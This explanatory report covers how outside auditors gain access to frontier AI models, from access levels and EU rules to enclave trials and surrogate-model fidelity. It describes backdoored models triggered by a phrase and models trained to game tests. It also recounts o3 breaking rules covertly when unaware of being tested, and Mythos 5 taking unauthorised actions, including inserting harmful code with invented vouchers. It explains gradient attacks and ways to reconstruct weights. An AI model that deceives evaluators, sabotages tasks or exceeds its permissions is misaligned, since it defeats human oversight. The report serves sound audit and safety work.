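Casper and colleagues argue that prompts alone cannot show how a model will behave, because there are far too many possible prompts to try. Some failures also need an unusual trigger. For example, someone could tamper with a model's training so that it writes insecure code whenever a prompt contains a certain phrase. An auditor who doesn't know the phrase will probably never type it, so the model will pass. Developers who know the test questions can also train a model to answer them well without fixing the underlying flaw. Asking the model to explain itself helps little, since language models' explanations often don't match the reasoning that produced the answer.

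Gradients show an auditor which changes to a prompt would make a forbidden answer more likely, so a program can use them to improve an attack step by step. The resulting prompt is often gibberish that no human tester would have tried. An auditor can also look for a small change to the activations that makes the model misbehave. If none works, the model may also be robust to hostile prompts, although Casper and colleagues' evidence for this comes from image models. Fine-tuning, a short extra round of training, can reveal dangerous abilities that safety training has hidden but not removed.

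Casper and colleagues use sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, to illustrate the value of reading activations. An auditor might want to know whether a model adapts its answers to a user's politics. Testing prompts can find examples of this but can't rule it out. If no classifier could tell from the activations whether the user was conservative or liberal, that would be much stronger evidence that the model doesn't adapt, because it would have nothing to adapt to. This result would be rare in practice, since a capable model that has just read "I'm a conservative" almost certainly represents that fact somewhere. The auditor would then still have to find out whether the model uses it, for example with activation patching.

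White-box methods can also miss problems. Casper and colleagues accept that interpretability tools are imperfect, but they argue that deeper access allows more scrutiny. They also want audit reports to state what access the auditor had, so that readers can judge how far to trust an audit that found no problems.

### Access without a copy of the weights

Auditors can study a model's internals without holding its weights. Under structured access, the company keeps the model on its own servers and gives approved researchers an interface that does more than the public one. In a 2023 report from Oxford, Benjamin Bucknall and Robert Trager examined what researchers would need from such an interface. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) describe the dimensions of access that report identified, including sampling, inspection, fine-tuning and modification, in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party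 Access to Frontier AI*. Sampling means controlling how the model picks each token. Inspection means looking at internal values, which is enough to train probes and sparse autoencoders. Activation patching and steering also require modification.

Bucknall and Trager found little clarity about which interface functions would help researchers most. Casper and colleagues suggest one way to keep the interface flexible. The company would give auditors full access to a mock version of the model. Auditors would write and debug their experiments on it, and the company would then run the finished code on the real model. NNsight users do something similar when they test an experiment on fake tensors before sending it to the National Deep Inference Fabric.

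Auditors who need unrestricted access could work in a secure room at the company. Casper and colleagues compare this to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors to visit nuclear facilities.

### Three levels of access

Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, sort these options into three access levels. Each includes everything in the level before it:

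| Level | What the auditor gets | What the auditor can do |
|---|---|---|
| AL1, black-box | Prompts and outputs before release, raw reasoning text, checkpoints, a version trained without refusals, filters on or off | Find obvious dangers and estimate what the model could do without safeguards |
| AL2, grey-box | Token probabilities, control over sampling, fine-tuning on the auditor's own data, the safety filters' responses | Measure behaviour more precisely, bring out hidden abilities and test the safeguards harder |
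| AL3, white-box | Activations and gradients, fine-tuning towards any objective, direct access to the filters | Train probes, patch activations, steer the model and run gradient-based attacks |

The levels also differ in how much information and time auditors get. At AL1 the company discloses the model's standing instructions and the topics it excluded from the training data, while at AL3 it provides full internal test reports. Auditors have at least 20 business days at the first two levels and longer at AL3.

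Token probabilities help auditors a lot when a behaviour is rare. Suppose a model gives a dangerous one-word answer once in 1,000 tries. An auditor with only black-box access needs about 3,000 tries for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, while an auditor with token probabilities can read the 0.1% from a single run. This works less well for long answers, because the same harmful advice can be worded in many ways, each with its own probability.

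The levels are less clear about activations. Charnock and colleagues include "inner neuron activations" in their general description of grey-box access but leave them out of the detailed list for AL2. Hurel and colleagues use the same three levels but put selected activations in AL2. They also place raw reasoning text in AL2, whereas Charnock and colleagues place it in AL1. Readers of an audit report that mentions only "AL2 access" therefore could not tell whether the auditor could have trained a probe.

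### What companies gave auditors in 2026

In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues wrote that no outside evaluator had yet piloted white-box access on a closed model. They relied on public information, so a confidential arrangement may have existed. Four months later, in *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), Apollo Research was still asking companies to share activations, which suggests that few or none did so routinely. Apollo, a London organisation that tests models for deception, says it has worked with all the leading developers on pre-release tests.

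Government institutes get some of the deepest access. Anthropic said in September 2025 that government researchers had received models at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations and data from its safety filters (Ticong, 2026, *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*). Charnock and colleagues report that OpenAI and Anthropic have given the UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, details of how the companies' safeguards work and where they are weak.

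Auditors can learn a lot from this access even without activations. In 2026 the UK institute ran hacking tests on Claude Mythos 5 and other models with the developers' cyber safeguards disabled. It recorded 19 unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. In one case, an agent tried to slip harmful code into a public software project and invented people to vouch for it. The institute also found Mythos 5 about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, according to Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

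METR, a non-profit that measures how well AI systems carry out long tasks, tests models from several companies. Anthropic reported that METR's tests of Mythos 5 and Fable 5.1 supported Anthropic's view that each model remained well below the level of the company's engineers in AI research. For an earlier evaluation, OpenAI gave METR a statement that the evaluation's findings did not contradict OpenAI's internal results. METR could use the statement to interpret its findings, but had to trust that it was accurate.

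Less is publicly known about Google. Stan (2026), in *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*, reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI have agreed to US government reviews before release. Charnock and colleagues add that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have offered some control over sampling.

Auditors often have too little time to use deeper access even if they get it. Apollo and the UK institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) ranks audits on a separate scale of four assurance levels. It places the best current audits at the lowest level, where auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them.

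Companies can also withdraw voluntary access. Unnamed people told the Financial Times that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to give the UK institute Claude Mythos 5.1 before release. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the first time the institute had missed pre-release tests of an Anthropic model. Anthropic had restricted Mythos 5.1 to selected US organisations because of its abilities in cybersecurity and biology. But Ticong notes that the institute was able to test Mythos 5, which had been under similar restrictions.

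Later that month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from the institute until US authorities had tested them. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) reports that a US official called this the policy for every new frontier model. That policy may also explain the Mythos 5.1 decision. Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026) reports that the aim was to secure American systems first.

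The Trump administration dropped the request in October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said he was "very confident" that the institute could test the latest models, but would not promise that the arrangement would last.

### What the EU Code of Practice requires

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice describes how companies that sign it can meet the AI Act's requirements for the most powerful models. Its safety provisions cover both in-house and outside evaluators, and commentators disagree about how similar the two groups' access should be.

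Appendix 3.4 sets out what evaluation teams need. Apollo Research reads it as covering in-house evaluators, whose "adequate access" includes reasoning text and, where appropriate, activations, gradients and the raw scores behind token probabilities. Charnock and colleagues think it covers outside evaluators too. On their reading, outsiders should also get relevant training data, past test results and at least 20 business days for most evaluations.

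Appendix 3.5 covers independent external evaluators. Hurel and colleagues say the Code commits companies to giving them "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including access to internal components where appropriate. Measure 3.5, a separate provision, covers monitoring after release. It entitles outside evaluators to the model versions with the fewest safety measures and to the models' reasoning text.

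The Code does not define "appropriate" access, but it refers to three standards, which are best practice, the state of the art and more innovative methods. Charnock and colleagues interpret these as corresponding to AL1, AL2 and AL3 respectively, and warn that meeting either of the first two standards may not be enough to comply.

Their method also shows a weakness in the Code. They put white-box access beyond the state of the art partly because no company has tried it with outside evaluators. If regulators reason the same way, companies can keep the standard low by all refusing to go further. Apollo wants official guidelines to specify what access the state of the art requires. Until then, a company could probably sign the Code and still refuse to give outsiders access to activations.

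### Apollo's case for activations

Apollo's main concern is evaluation awareness. If a model can detect that it is being tested, its good behaviour is weak evidence of how it will behave in use. Auditors with access to the raw reasoning text can look for remarks about being tested, and system cards for recent models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta report such remarks.

Apollo and OpenAI investigated whether these thoughts change behaviour by editing the written reasoning of o3, an OpenAI model released in 2025. They counted covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule:

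| Edit to o3's reasoning | Covert actions before | Covert actions after |
|---|---|---|
| Remove thoughts about being tested | 13.2% | 24.2% |
| Insert thoughts about being tested | 24.5% | 18.6% |

Removing the thoughts almost doubled the rate, and inserting them cut it by about a quarter. The two starting rates differ, so the edits probably used different sets of answers. Editing probably didn't simply confuse the model, because confusion alone would not explain why o3 behaved worse after one edit and better after the other.

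The experiment is good evidence that auditors need to be able to edit a model's reasoning, which ordinary black-box access does not allow. It is weaker evidence that they need access to activations, because the researchers changed only text. To justify access to activations, Apollo relies on the claim that models can recognise a test without writing that they have done so, which Anthropic's in-house work on Claude supports. Apollo also argues that activations are harder to disguise through training than text is, which is plausible, but it cites no experiment that compares the two.

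Apollo wants auditors to get activations by default whenever they have reason to suspect evaluation awareness or deliberate underperformance. Some developers can also make a model less likely to recognize a test by steering it along certain directions in its activations. As a compromise, Apollo proposes giving outside auditors a version of the model with a switch for this steering, without showing them the vectors. Auditors would have to trust that the developer had found the right direction, but they could see whether the model behaved worse with the switch on.

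Another proposal is parity, under which outside auditors get the same kinds of access as the company's own testers unless the company can show that the auditors don't need it. This is practical because the company has already built the tools. However, a company that does little interpretability work would have to give outsiders little access. Apollo has a stake in the outcome because deeper access would make its audits more valuable.

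### Why developers refuse

Developers' most serious objection is that someone could steal the weights. The Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British security think tank, held three workshops on such risks between October and December 2025, with support from Google. Hurel and colleagues drew on these and on consultations, involving 39 experts in all, to rate the risks of different kinds of access. A selection:

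| Kind of access | Model theft | Tampering with the model | Bypassing safeguards | Accidental exposure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Medium | Not rated | High | Low |
| Reading internals | High | Not rated | Medium | High |
| Changing internals | Medium | High | High | Medium |

These are expert judgements, and many of the incidents behind them did not involve auditors. One of the closest to an audit is Meta's release of its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, after which the full weights appeared on a public file-sharing network. However, those researchers had copies of the model, which auditors would not receive under structured access.

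The table also rates reading weights and reading activations together. The "high" rating for theft mainly reflects the danger that someone copies the weights. An auditor who receives only activations from a few layers poses a much smaller risk, so the table is a poor argument for refusing such access.

Activations can still reveal trade secrets. The length of a vector gives away the model's width, and even the scores for each token can do so. The model computes them as

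s = Uh,

where h is the final vector, U is the unembedding matrix and s is the list of scores. Every possible list of scores is a combination of U's columns, and there is one column for each number in h. An outsider who collects enough lists can calculate how many are independent of one another, which normally equals the width.

Seeing the values on both sides of a matrix is riskier. If a matrix W turns a vector x into y = Wx, and x has 7,168 numbers as in Kimi K3, 7,168 independent pairs of x and y are enough to solve for W. A single document of about that many tokens could supply them. Casper and colleagues warn that this kind of information may let outsiders reconstruct parts of a model.

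Vectors between whole layers are much harder to exploit because the calculation between them is not a single matrix. A company could therefore share some of the residual stream, or return only a probe's scores, while refusing requests for the values on both sides of a matrix. Casper and colleagues suggest a process for settling disputes over such requests.

Developers also worry that auditors will remember what they learn. Charnock and colleagues point out that an evaluator who works for several companies could carry knowledge from one to another. Confidentiality agreements reduce this risk. Casper and colleagues argue that employees may pose a greater risk, since AI companies regularly recruit each other's researchers.

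The objection about staff time is harder to dismiss. Someone has to set up the access, supervise it and answer questions, and the people who know how may be busy preparing the release. Charnock and colleagues suggest standard terms and a single contact person, which would save some negotiation. A 20-day audit could still delay a release, or the developer might change the model so much during the audit that the results no longer apply.

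Developers may have another reason that they are less likely to state. Casper and colleagues note that a thorough audit can expose poor performance or careless risk management, which could damage a company's reputation and create legal liability.

### Who bears the cost

The division of costs depends on where the model runs:

| Arrangement | Main costs to the developer | Main costs to the auditor |
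|---|---|---|
| Prompts before release | Computing, support staff, possible delay | Staff time |
| Interface to internals | The same, plus building and securing the interface | Learning the interface, protecting the results |
| Work at the company's offices | Secure rooms and supervision | Travel and security screening |
| A copy of the weights | Little engineering, but the greatest risk of theft | GPUs and very strong security |

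Hurel and colleagues make developers responsible for all the technical protections, such as isolated computing environments and accounts that expire automatically. They expect auditors to share most of the procedural and contractual work, including staff training and plans for reporting breaches. A developer may also require an assessment of the auditor's own security before granting access. These demands would burden a small non-profit more than a government institute, whose costs taxpayers cover.

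Public computing programmes help little with closed models. A NAIRR or EuroHPC allocation provides GPU time, but under structured access the model stays on the developer's machines, so the developer has to provide the computing free or charge the auditor for it.

If the developer pays for the whole audit, the auditor has a financial reason to avoid offending it. Brundage and colleagues call for new payment models that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they examine, and for public disclosure of financial ties. Developers also benefit from white-box audits, which can help them locate the cause of a fault and make their safety claims more credible. But Casper and colleagues doubt these benefits are enough, and expect companies to keep limiting access unless the law requires more.

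## Testing hidden weights in secure enclaves

A developer that gives auditors access to its weights risks a leak. If the auditors share their test questions with the developer, it may train its next model on them, even by accident. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites Xu and colleagues (2024), who found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of the 31 models they examined.

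A secure enclave is a hardware-isolated environment whose contents even the machine's operator cannot read. It could protect both the developer and the auditor. The developer loads the weights, the auditor loads the questions, and only the results they have agreed on come out. Three trials have tested parts of this arrangement since 2024, but none gave an auditor the activations of a closed model.

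### How an agreed test runs

Intel and AMD make processors that can run an enclave. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a new key and encrypts the enclave's memory with it. The operating system outside cannot read that memory, and according to Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper*, debugging tools that could watch or alter the program do not work inside. Nvidia's recent GPUs extend this protection to AI models by encrypting the link between processor and GPU, and the newest machines also encrypt the links between GPUs.

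Before either side sends anything, it needs evidence, called attestation, of which software is running inside the enclave. As each layer of software loads, the machine calculates its hash, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters a single character. The chip lists the hashes in a report and signs it with a private key derived from secrets that the manufacturer burned into the chip. Anyone can check the signature against the manufacturer's certificates. Each party also supplies a random number that must appear in its report, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new. The report contains a public key that the enclave has just created, which the party uses to open an encrypted connection only to that enclave.

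A hash is useful only to someone who knows which software it belongs to. Trask, Messing and colleagues therefore want all software above the chip's firmware to have public source code that produces an identical program with every build. Each party can then rebuild the software and compare hashes, or ask someone it trusts to do so.

The developer can place an encrypted copy of the weights on the machine and withhold the key. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* describes a system in which the enclave receives the key only after attestation succeeds, then decrypts the weights inside its protected memory. The auditor can send the questions in the same way.

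Both sides must also approve the code that will run, but that code may contain trade secrets. Trask, Messing and colleagues let each side black out parts of its code if those parts use only functions from an approved list. The list could include adding two arrays of numbers, for example, but not opening a network connection. Hidden code limited to such functions cannot send the other side's data out of the enclave.

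The enclave then runs the test, sends the agreed results to the agreed recipients and shuts down, which destroys its memory key. The results might be a single score, the model's full answers or its activations. An enclave can host either a black-box or a white-box audit, depending on which results the developer allows it to release.

### What both sides must still trust

Relying on a secure enclave means trusting the chip maker. If a chip's secrets leaked, or the manufacturer mishandled the keys used to certify its chips, a fake enclave could pass attestation. The lowest layers of firmware are also closed source, so nobody outside the manufacturer can rebuild them. But these layers are the same for every customer, which makes it hard for a cloud company to tamper with them to target one customer.

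Both sides also rely on the company that operates the machine. Encryption stops the operator from simply reading the machine's memory, but *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of cryptography and AI, explains that manufacturers gave up resistance to physical attacks for speed. Large cloud companies partly make up for this by guarding their buildings. This protection is weaker if the operator has a reason to attack the machine.

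Software inside the enclave can have security flaws too, and a flaw in any layer could expose everything. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) says it is unclear how well existing enclaves resist attackers and suggests that new chips may be necessary. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) also leaves open whether the security assumptions are acceptable. An auditor and a company that both want the test to work would need less protection than rival governments checking a treaty, but the weights of a leading model might also attract government hackers.

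Even with attestation, a developer could load an unusually well-behaved version of its model for the audit and serve a different one to customers. *Attestable Audits* (2025) proposes a public registry of signed test results, which would let users check that they are talking to a model that passed, and describes a prototype built with Amazon's enclaves. For this check to work, the company would presumably have to serve customers from attested machines too, which is a much larger commitment than one audit.

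### The 2024 rehearsal with GPT-2

OpenMined is a non-profit that develops PySyft, free software for running code on data that belongs to someone else. In 2024 it tested an enclave with staff from the UK institute and Anthropic. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues report in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation* that the test used GPT-2, a small public model from 2019, in place of Anthropic's models and five rows from a public set of biology questions in place of the institute's tests, so no real secrets were at risk.

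Each organisation set up a server with its real asset and a mock version with the same format but invented contents. A researcher wrote the test code using the mocks and submitted it with rules for how the code could use the assets and who could receive the results. Staff at both organisations reviewed and approved the submission. The servers then sent GPT-2 and the questions to an enclave on Microsoft's cloud that ran on an AMD processor and an Nvidia H100. The enclave returned the results to the researcher and shut down.

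Writing, approving and running the test took 28 minutes and 3 seconds, with everyone on the same call. Transfers and computing took only 1 minute and 11 seconds, so people spent almost 27 minutes on a five-question test of a public model. The review would surely take longer if the code were complicated and a mistake could expose a valuable model.

*Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) describes the pilot as a success because each party got the information it needed and could refuse any computation. The pilot provides evidence about cooperation but little about security, since a thief would have gained nothing from breaking in.

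The researcher could also see GPT-2's full architecture, which a company would want to hide in a real audit. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues suggest NNsight as one way to write experiments without seeing the whole architecture. They also warn that on larger clusters, the timing of messages between GPUs could reveal something about the model even when the messages are encrypted.

### A closed Gemini model and private questions

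On 27 August, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) announced the first test with real secrets on both sides. Google DeepMind took part, and the model tested was Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small closed model. The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, tested it with unused prompts from MLCommons, a group that develops AI benchmarks. The prompts covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Singapore's AI Safety Institute ran a separate test with its own prompts about harmful content in a Singaporean context.

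According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluation was double-blind in the sense that neither tester could see the weights, and Google DeepMind could see neither the prompts nor the responses.

The testers saw only the model's outputs, which AVERI decrypted and its staff judged. Trask, Messing and colleagues mention activation probes and steering as reasons some evaluators ask for weights, but they do not describe any activations, gradients or token probabilities leaving the enclave. Auditors would call this black-box access, with better protection for the questions. The researchers do not publish Gemini's scores, so the test provides evidence about the method but not about the model's safety.

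The hardware was a single 80 GB H100. If the GPU's memory held all the weights at 16 bits each, the model had fewer than 40 billion of them. Publishing the type of machine therefore revealed a rough upper limit on the model's size, the kind of detail that developers often keep secret.

Some of the protection was also incomplete. Google would have needed to do a lot of engineering to run Gemini using only functions from open-source libraries, so part of its code did not go through the approved-list check. AVERI knew this and went ahead. Outsiders could not rebuild the enclave's operating system exactly, because each build uses Google's private signing keys. Google's own service signed and verified the attestation report.

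These gaps matter more because Google also ran the cloud. An enclave's privacy guarantee assumes that the cloud operator and the chip maker will not collude, and it is most convincing when the operator has no interest in the data. Here, AVERI wanted to hide its questions from Google, which also vouched for the software and supplied code that AVERI could not fully inspect. There is no sign that Google looked at the questions, but AVERI had to trust it more than the term "double-blind" suggests. A neutral cloud company would suit the auditor better, although Google would then have to trust that company with its weights.

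Trask, Messing and colleagues say the main obstacle is still the human work of legal agreements and code review, as in 2024. They next want to use GPU clusters, which they would need for models with trillions of parameters.

### Copying activations out of GLM-5.1

Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, tried the part that the Gemini test left out. Its adviser Alejandro Tlaie Boria had already written a paper with a colleague on how outsiders could safely get deeper than black-box access, *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025). For the trial, he ran vLLM-Lens in an enclave with eight H200 GPUs and captured activations from GLM-5.1, an open-weight model with about 744 billion parameters.

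*Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026) is the most detailed public account. McCann-Sayles and Verma work for Tinfoil, the company whose enclave platform Pour Demain used, so they have a commercial interest in making the method look practical. They report that encryption slowed activation capture on GLM-5.1 by 33–38%, compared with about 5–7% for normal serving.

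The difference comes from how a processor controls a GPU. Producing a token takes hundreds of small calculations, and the processor has to start each one on the GPU. To save time, vLLM normally uses CUDA Graphs, a feature of Nvidia's software that records the whole sequence of instructions once so that the processor can replay it with a single instruction.

vLLM-Lens copies activations with hooks, which are short pieces of Python code that run on the processor as the model reaches each layer. During a replay, the GPU works through all the layers without going back to Python, so the hooks would never run. The plug-in therefore switches CUDA Graphs off, and the processor sends every instruction separately again.

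Encryption makes each of these instructions more expensive but hardly affects the calculations on the GPU. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, measured the effect on a newer Nvidia GPU, the B200. Sending one instruction took 3.45 microseconds without encryption and 15.7 with it. They then timed one step of an artificial language model that needs about 181 instructions:

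| How the processor sends the instructions | Unencrypted | Encrypted | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| One at a time | 2,644 µs | 6,358 µs | 2.41 times |
| As one CUDA Graph | 2,500 µs | 2,589 µs | 1.04 times |

An extra 12 microseconds for each of 181 instructions adds about 2,200 microseconds, or 60% of the increase in the first row. Asad and Grunseid treat 12 microseconds as a minimum, and measured about 31 per instruction on a machine with eight GPUs in confidential mode.

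Tinfoil's figures follow the same pattern:

| Set-up | Unencrypted | Encrypted | Increase | Increase on GLM-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| vLLM with CUDA Graphs | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% | 6.7% |
| vLLM without CUDA Graphs | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% | not given |
| vLLM-Lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% | 33.4% |

The times appear to be for a different model, because McCann-Sayles and Verma add the GLM-5.1 percentages in brackets. If so, the 38% at the top of their range is not for GLM-5.1. In the middle row, vLLM without the hooks is almost as sensitive to encryption, as long as CUDA Graphs are off. The hooks add a few percentage points at most.

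The percentages also leave out the larger slowdown from turning off CUDA Graphs, which made the model about 3.6 times slower even without encryption. Encrypted capture took 4.9 times as long as ordinary unencrypted serving. An auditor would therefore save more time by improving the capture tool than by removing the encryption. Processing many prompts at once should also help, because each instruction then applies to all of them.

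Better tools already exist. Ko and colleagues describe IBM's vLLM Hook, which reserves a fixed area of memory for each layer's activations and includes the copying in the recorded sequence. *OrigaMI* (2026) presents a system that can run probes and steer a model with CUDA Graphs on. McCann-Sayles and Verma suggest a simpler change to vLLM-Lens: switching off CUDA Graph recording only for the layers an auditor wants to see. If these methods work equally well in an enclave, encryption overhead during capture could fall close to its level in normal serving.

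Copying the activations also takes time, but probably not enough to prevent such audits. Asad and Grunseid measured about 10 GB per second over the encrypted link between the processor and one GPU. At that speed, the link could carry the residual stream from every layer of Kimi K3 for about 7,500 tokens per second.

Tlaie has since joined OpenMined to lead its work on AI audits. OpenMined's *Enabling Better AI Audits with Privacy‑Enhancing Technologies* (2026), the page for a November event, reports 5–7% extra time on a 744-billion-parameter model. This matches the figure for normal serving, so it probably does not include activation capture with vLLM-Lens.

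The trial shows that an auditor can study the internals of a very large model inside an enclave at a tolerable cost. Because it used GLM-5.1, which anyone can download, it did not test whether a company would allow this on a closed model, or whether the limits on what leaves the enclave would stop a determined thief.

### Capping what researchers can download

David Bau, who leads the National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), proposed a way to limit theft without relying on enclaves. In *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (July 2024), he imagined a network of hosts that would let outsiders experiment on closed models as they do on NDIF's open ones. Some hosts could be neutral third parties trusted by both the companies that own the models and the people who experiment on them.

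Bau's protection for closed models is a limit on downloads. Weights are enormous, while the result of an experiment is usually small. Suppose a model has a trillion weights at 16 bits, or 2 TB, and the host lets all its users together download 5 GB a day. Copying the weights would take at least

2,000 GB ÷ 5 GB per day = 400 days,

even if the thief used the whole allowance every day. The host would have more than a year to notice, and by then the model would probably be out of date.

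The same 5 GB a day leaves plenty of room for research. Patching every location in Llama 3.1 405B for a hundred prompts produces about half a megabyte of scores, so researchers could download the results of 10,000 such experiments a day. But they could download the full residual stream for only about 1,200 tokens, so they would have to train probes and sparse autoencoders on the host's machines.

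The 400-day estimate depends on favourable assumptions. A thief who could compress the weights to 4 bits each would need only 100 days. If the host gave each user a separate allowance of 5 GB a day, ten users working together could copy the full 2 TB in 40 days. Bau's argument compares the size of the model with the bandwidth of all users combined, so the host has to count everyone's downloads together.

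A cap also doesn't protect small secrets. The number of layers fits in one byte. One square matrix as wide as Kimi K3's residual stream takes up about 100 MB at 16 bits, a fiftieth of the daily allowance. A company may also want to protect its hidden instructions, its training methods or the model's answers to dangerous questions, all of which can fit in a short text. The host would have to restrict what kinds of information leave as well as how much.

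The cap also doesn't protect the auditor. Whoever runs the service can read the auditor's questions, and the auditor has to trust the host to run the right model. Enclaves address both problems, so they work well with the cap.

### The 2026 design and its missing layer

*Securing deep third-party frontier AI evaluations*, a 2026 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, combines an enclave with controls on what leaves it. The enclave protects the weights and the auditor's tests. An "Evaluation Instrumentation Interface" gives auditors information from inside the model without showing them the raw weights. A checking system screens everything auditors take out, limiting how much of the model they could reconstruct. The paper offers three ways to run the service, each dividing trust differently between the parties, in the hope that more developers will accept at least one.

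According to the paper, the enclave technology is ready for use. The interface is still a design that has to be built and tested. Pour Demain's trial did part of this work, using vLLM-Lens with access controls, but a standard interface would have to work with many developers' software and define which measurements are safe to release. An auditor may need hundreds of measurements, which together can reveal more than any single one.

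*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* describes the same gap between the secure auditing infrastructure that is possible and what exists. The ICML paper recommends a small pilot facility. OpenMined and Pour Demain scheduled an event in Brussels for 16 November 2026 to present a proposal for a European pilot, and staff from the EU AI Office were due to join the panel. Such a pilot could build the interface using open-weight models, but a developer would have to put a closed model inside to test whether it protects real secrets.

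## Whether findings from open models hold for closed ones

Secure access to hidden weights is still at the trial stage, so researchers who want to understand Claude or GPT usually study an open-weight model instead, which they call a surrogate model.

Research on a surrogate model can support two claims about a closed one. The first is that a finding transfers. For example, if Llama detects harmful requests using a certain direction in its activations, GPT does too. The second is that a method transfers, so a procedure that finds such a direction in Llama would also find one in GPT. The second claim can be true when the first is false, because the procedure may find a different direction in each model. An outsider who cannot run the procedure on GPT needs the first claim to be true.

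### What a closed model's probabilities reveal

*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues at Meta, 2026) is the most direct test of the first claim. It compared eleven models from the Llama, Qwen, GPT and Gemini families. Its measurement had to work on closed models, some of which return the probabilities of the most likely next tokens but never their activations.

Suppose a model must answer "true" or "false". Its last layer produces a vector z, and the unembedding matrix contains a vector u for each token. The score for "true" is the dot product z·u_true, which means multiplying the two vectors number by number and adding up the results. After softmax,

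log P(true) = z·u_true − C

C depends on the scores of every token in the vocabulary, so an outsider who sees only a few probabilities cannot calculate it. But C is the same for "false", and subtraction removes it:

ℓ = log P(true) − log P(false) = z·(u_true − u_false) = z·v

This quantity, ℓ, is the log-odds. When it is 0, the two answers are equally likely, and when it is 4, "true" is about 55 times as likely as "false". Because v is fixed for a given model and task, we can use two published probabilities to measure the hidden vector z exactly along one direction.

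To find out how much the answer depends on a particular sentence, the researcher deletes it from the prompt and asks again:

Δℓ = ℓ(full prompt) − ℓ(prompt without the sentence) = Δz·v

Chlenski and colleagues call Δℓ the sentence's attribution. It is positive if the sentence pushed the model towards "true". Deleting a sentence can change z a great deal without affecting the answer. If v is (1, 1), for example, a change of (5, −5) leaves the log-odds where they were, while the smaller change (1, 1) moves them by 2. The size of the change and its alignment with v both matter:

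Δℓ = ‖Δz‖ ‖v‖ cos(Δz, v)

On an open model, researchers can measure these parts separately.

To compare two models, the team collected the same measurement from both across a whole benchmark and calculated the squared correlation, r². A value of 1 means one model's numbers predict the other's perfectly after a change of scale, and 0 means they don't help at all.

### Two models with the same answer

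Suppose a passage has three sentences: "The museum opens every day of the week. A guided tour starts at noon on Mondays. Tickets cost €8." The question is whether the museum opens on Mondays. Two imaginary models give these log-odds:

| Sentence deleted | Model A: log-odds | Model A: attribution | Model B: log-odds | Model B: attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 | – | 4.0 | – |
| Opening days | 1.0 | 3.0 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
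| Guided tour | 3.5 | 0.5 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Ticket price | 4.0 | 0 | 4.0 | 0 |

Both models answer "true" with 98% probability, but model A relies mainly on the opening days and model B on the guided tour. The r² of their attributions is only 0.04. A researcher could correctly trace how model A processes the first sentence and still be wrong about model B.

### What the eleven models had in common

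The main benchmark was BoolQ, a set of 3,270 yes-or-no questions about short passages. The team ran five open-weight models itself and used the other six through companies' interfaces. These are the median r² values over pairs of models:

| Measurement on BoolQ | All pairs | Open surrogate and hosted model |
|---|---|---|
| Predictions (log-odds) | .718 | .669 |
| Attributions of sentences | .451 | .404 |
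| Attributions of single words | .168 | .130 |

A typical model's sentence attributions therefore account for slightly less than half of the variation in another's. For attributions to single words, the share is about a sixth.

Of the six hosted models in the right-hand column, only GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite are closed, so the column provides less evidence about closed models than it appears to. The other three are large Llamas, whose weights are public. The team says it used hosted versions of the 70-billion-parameter Llamas because it lacked computing capacity, although Meta itself developed these models.

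Agreement also varies a lot from pair to pair. Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B scored .826 on sentence attributions, while the lowest pair scored .031. Qwen 2.5 0.5B, the smallest model, agreed poorly with all the others. Pairs that agreed more on predictions almost always agreed more on attributions, so a researcher can use predictions to choose among possible surrogates.

The other benchmarks were WinoGrande (fill-in-the-blank questions with two options), ANLI (judging whether one statement follows from another) and RACE (a reading exam with four choices per question). Median agreement on WinoGrande was .224 for predictions and .152 for attributions. On RACE it was .791 for predictions and .334 for attributions. Because ANLI and RACE questions have more than two possible answers, the team used a generalised r² for them, and its magnitude can't be compared with the BoolQ figures.

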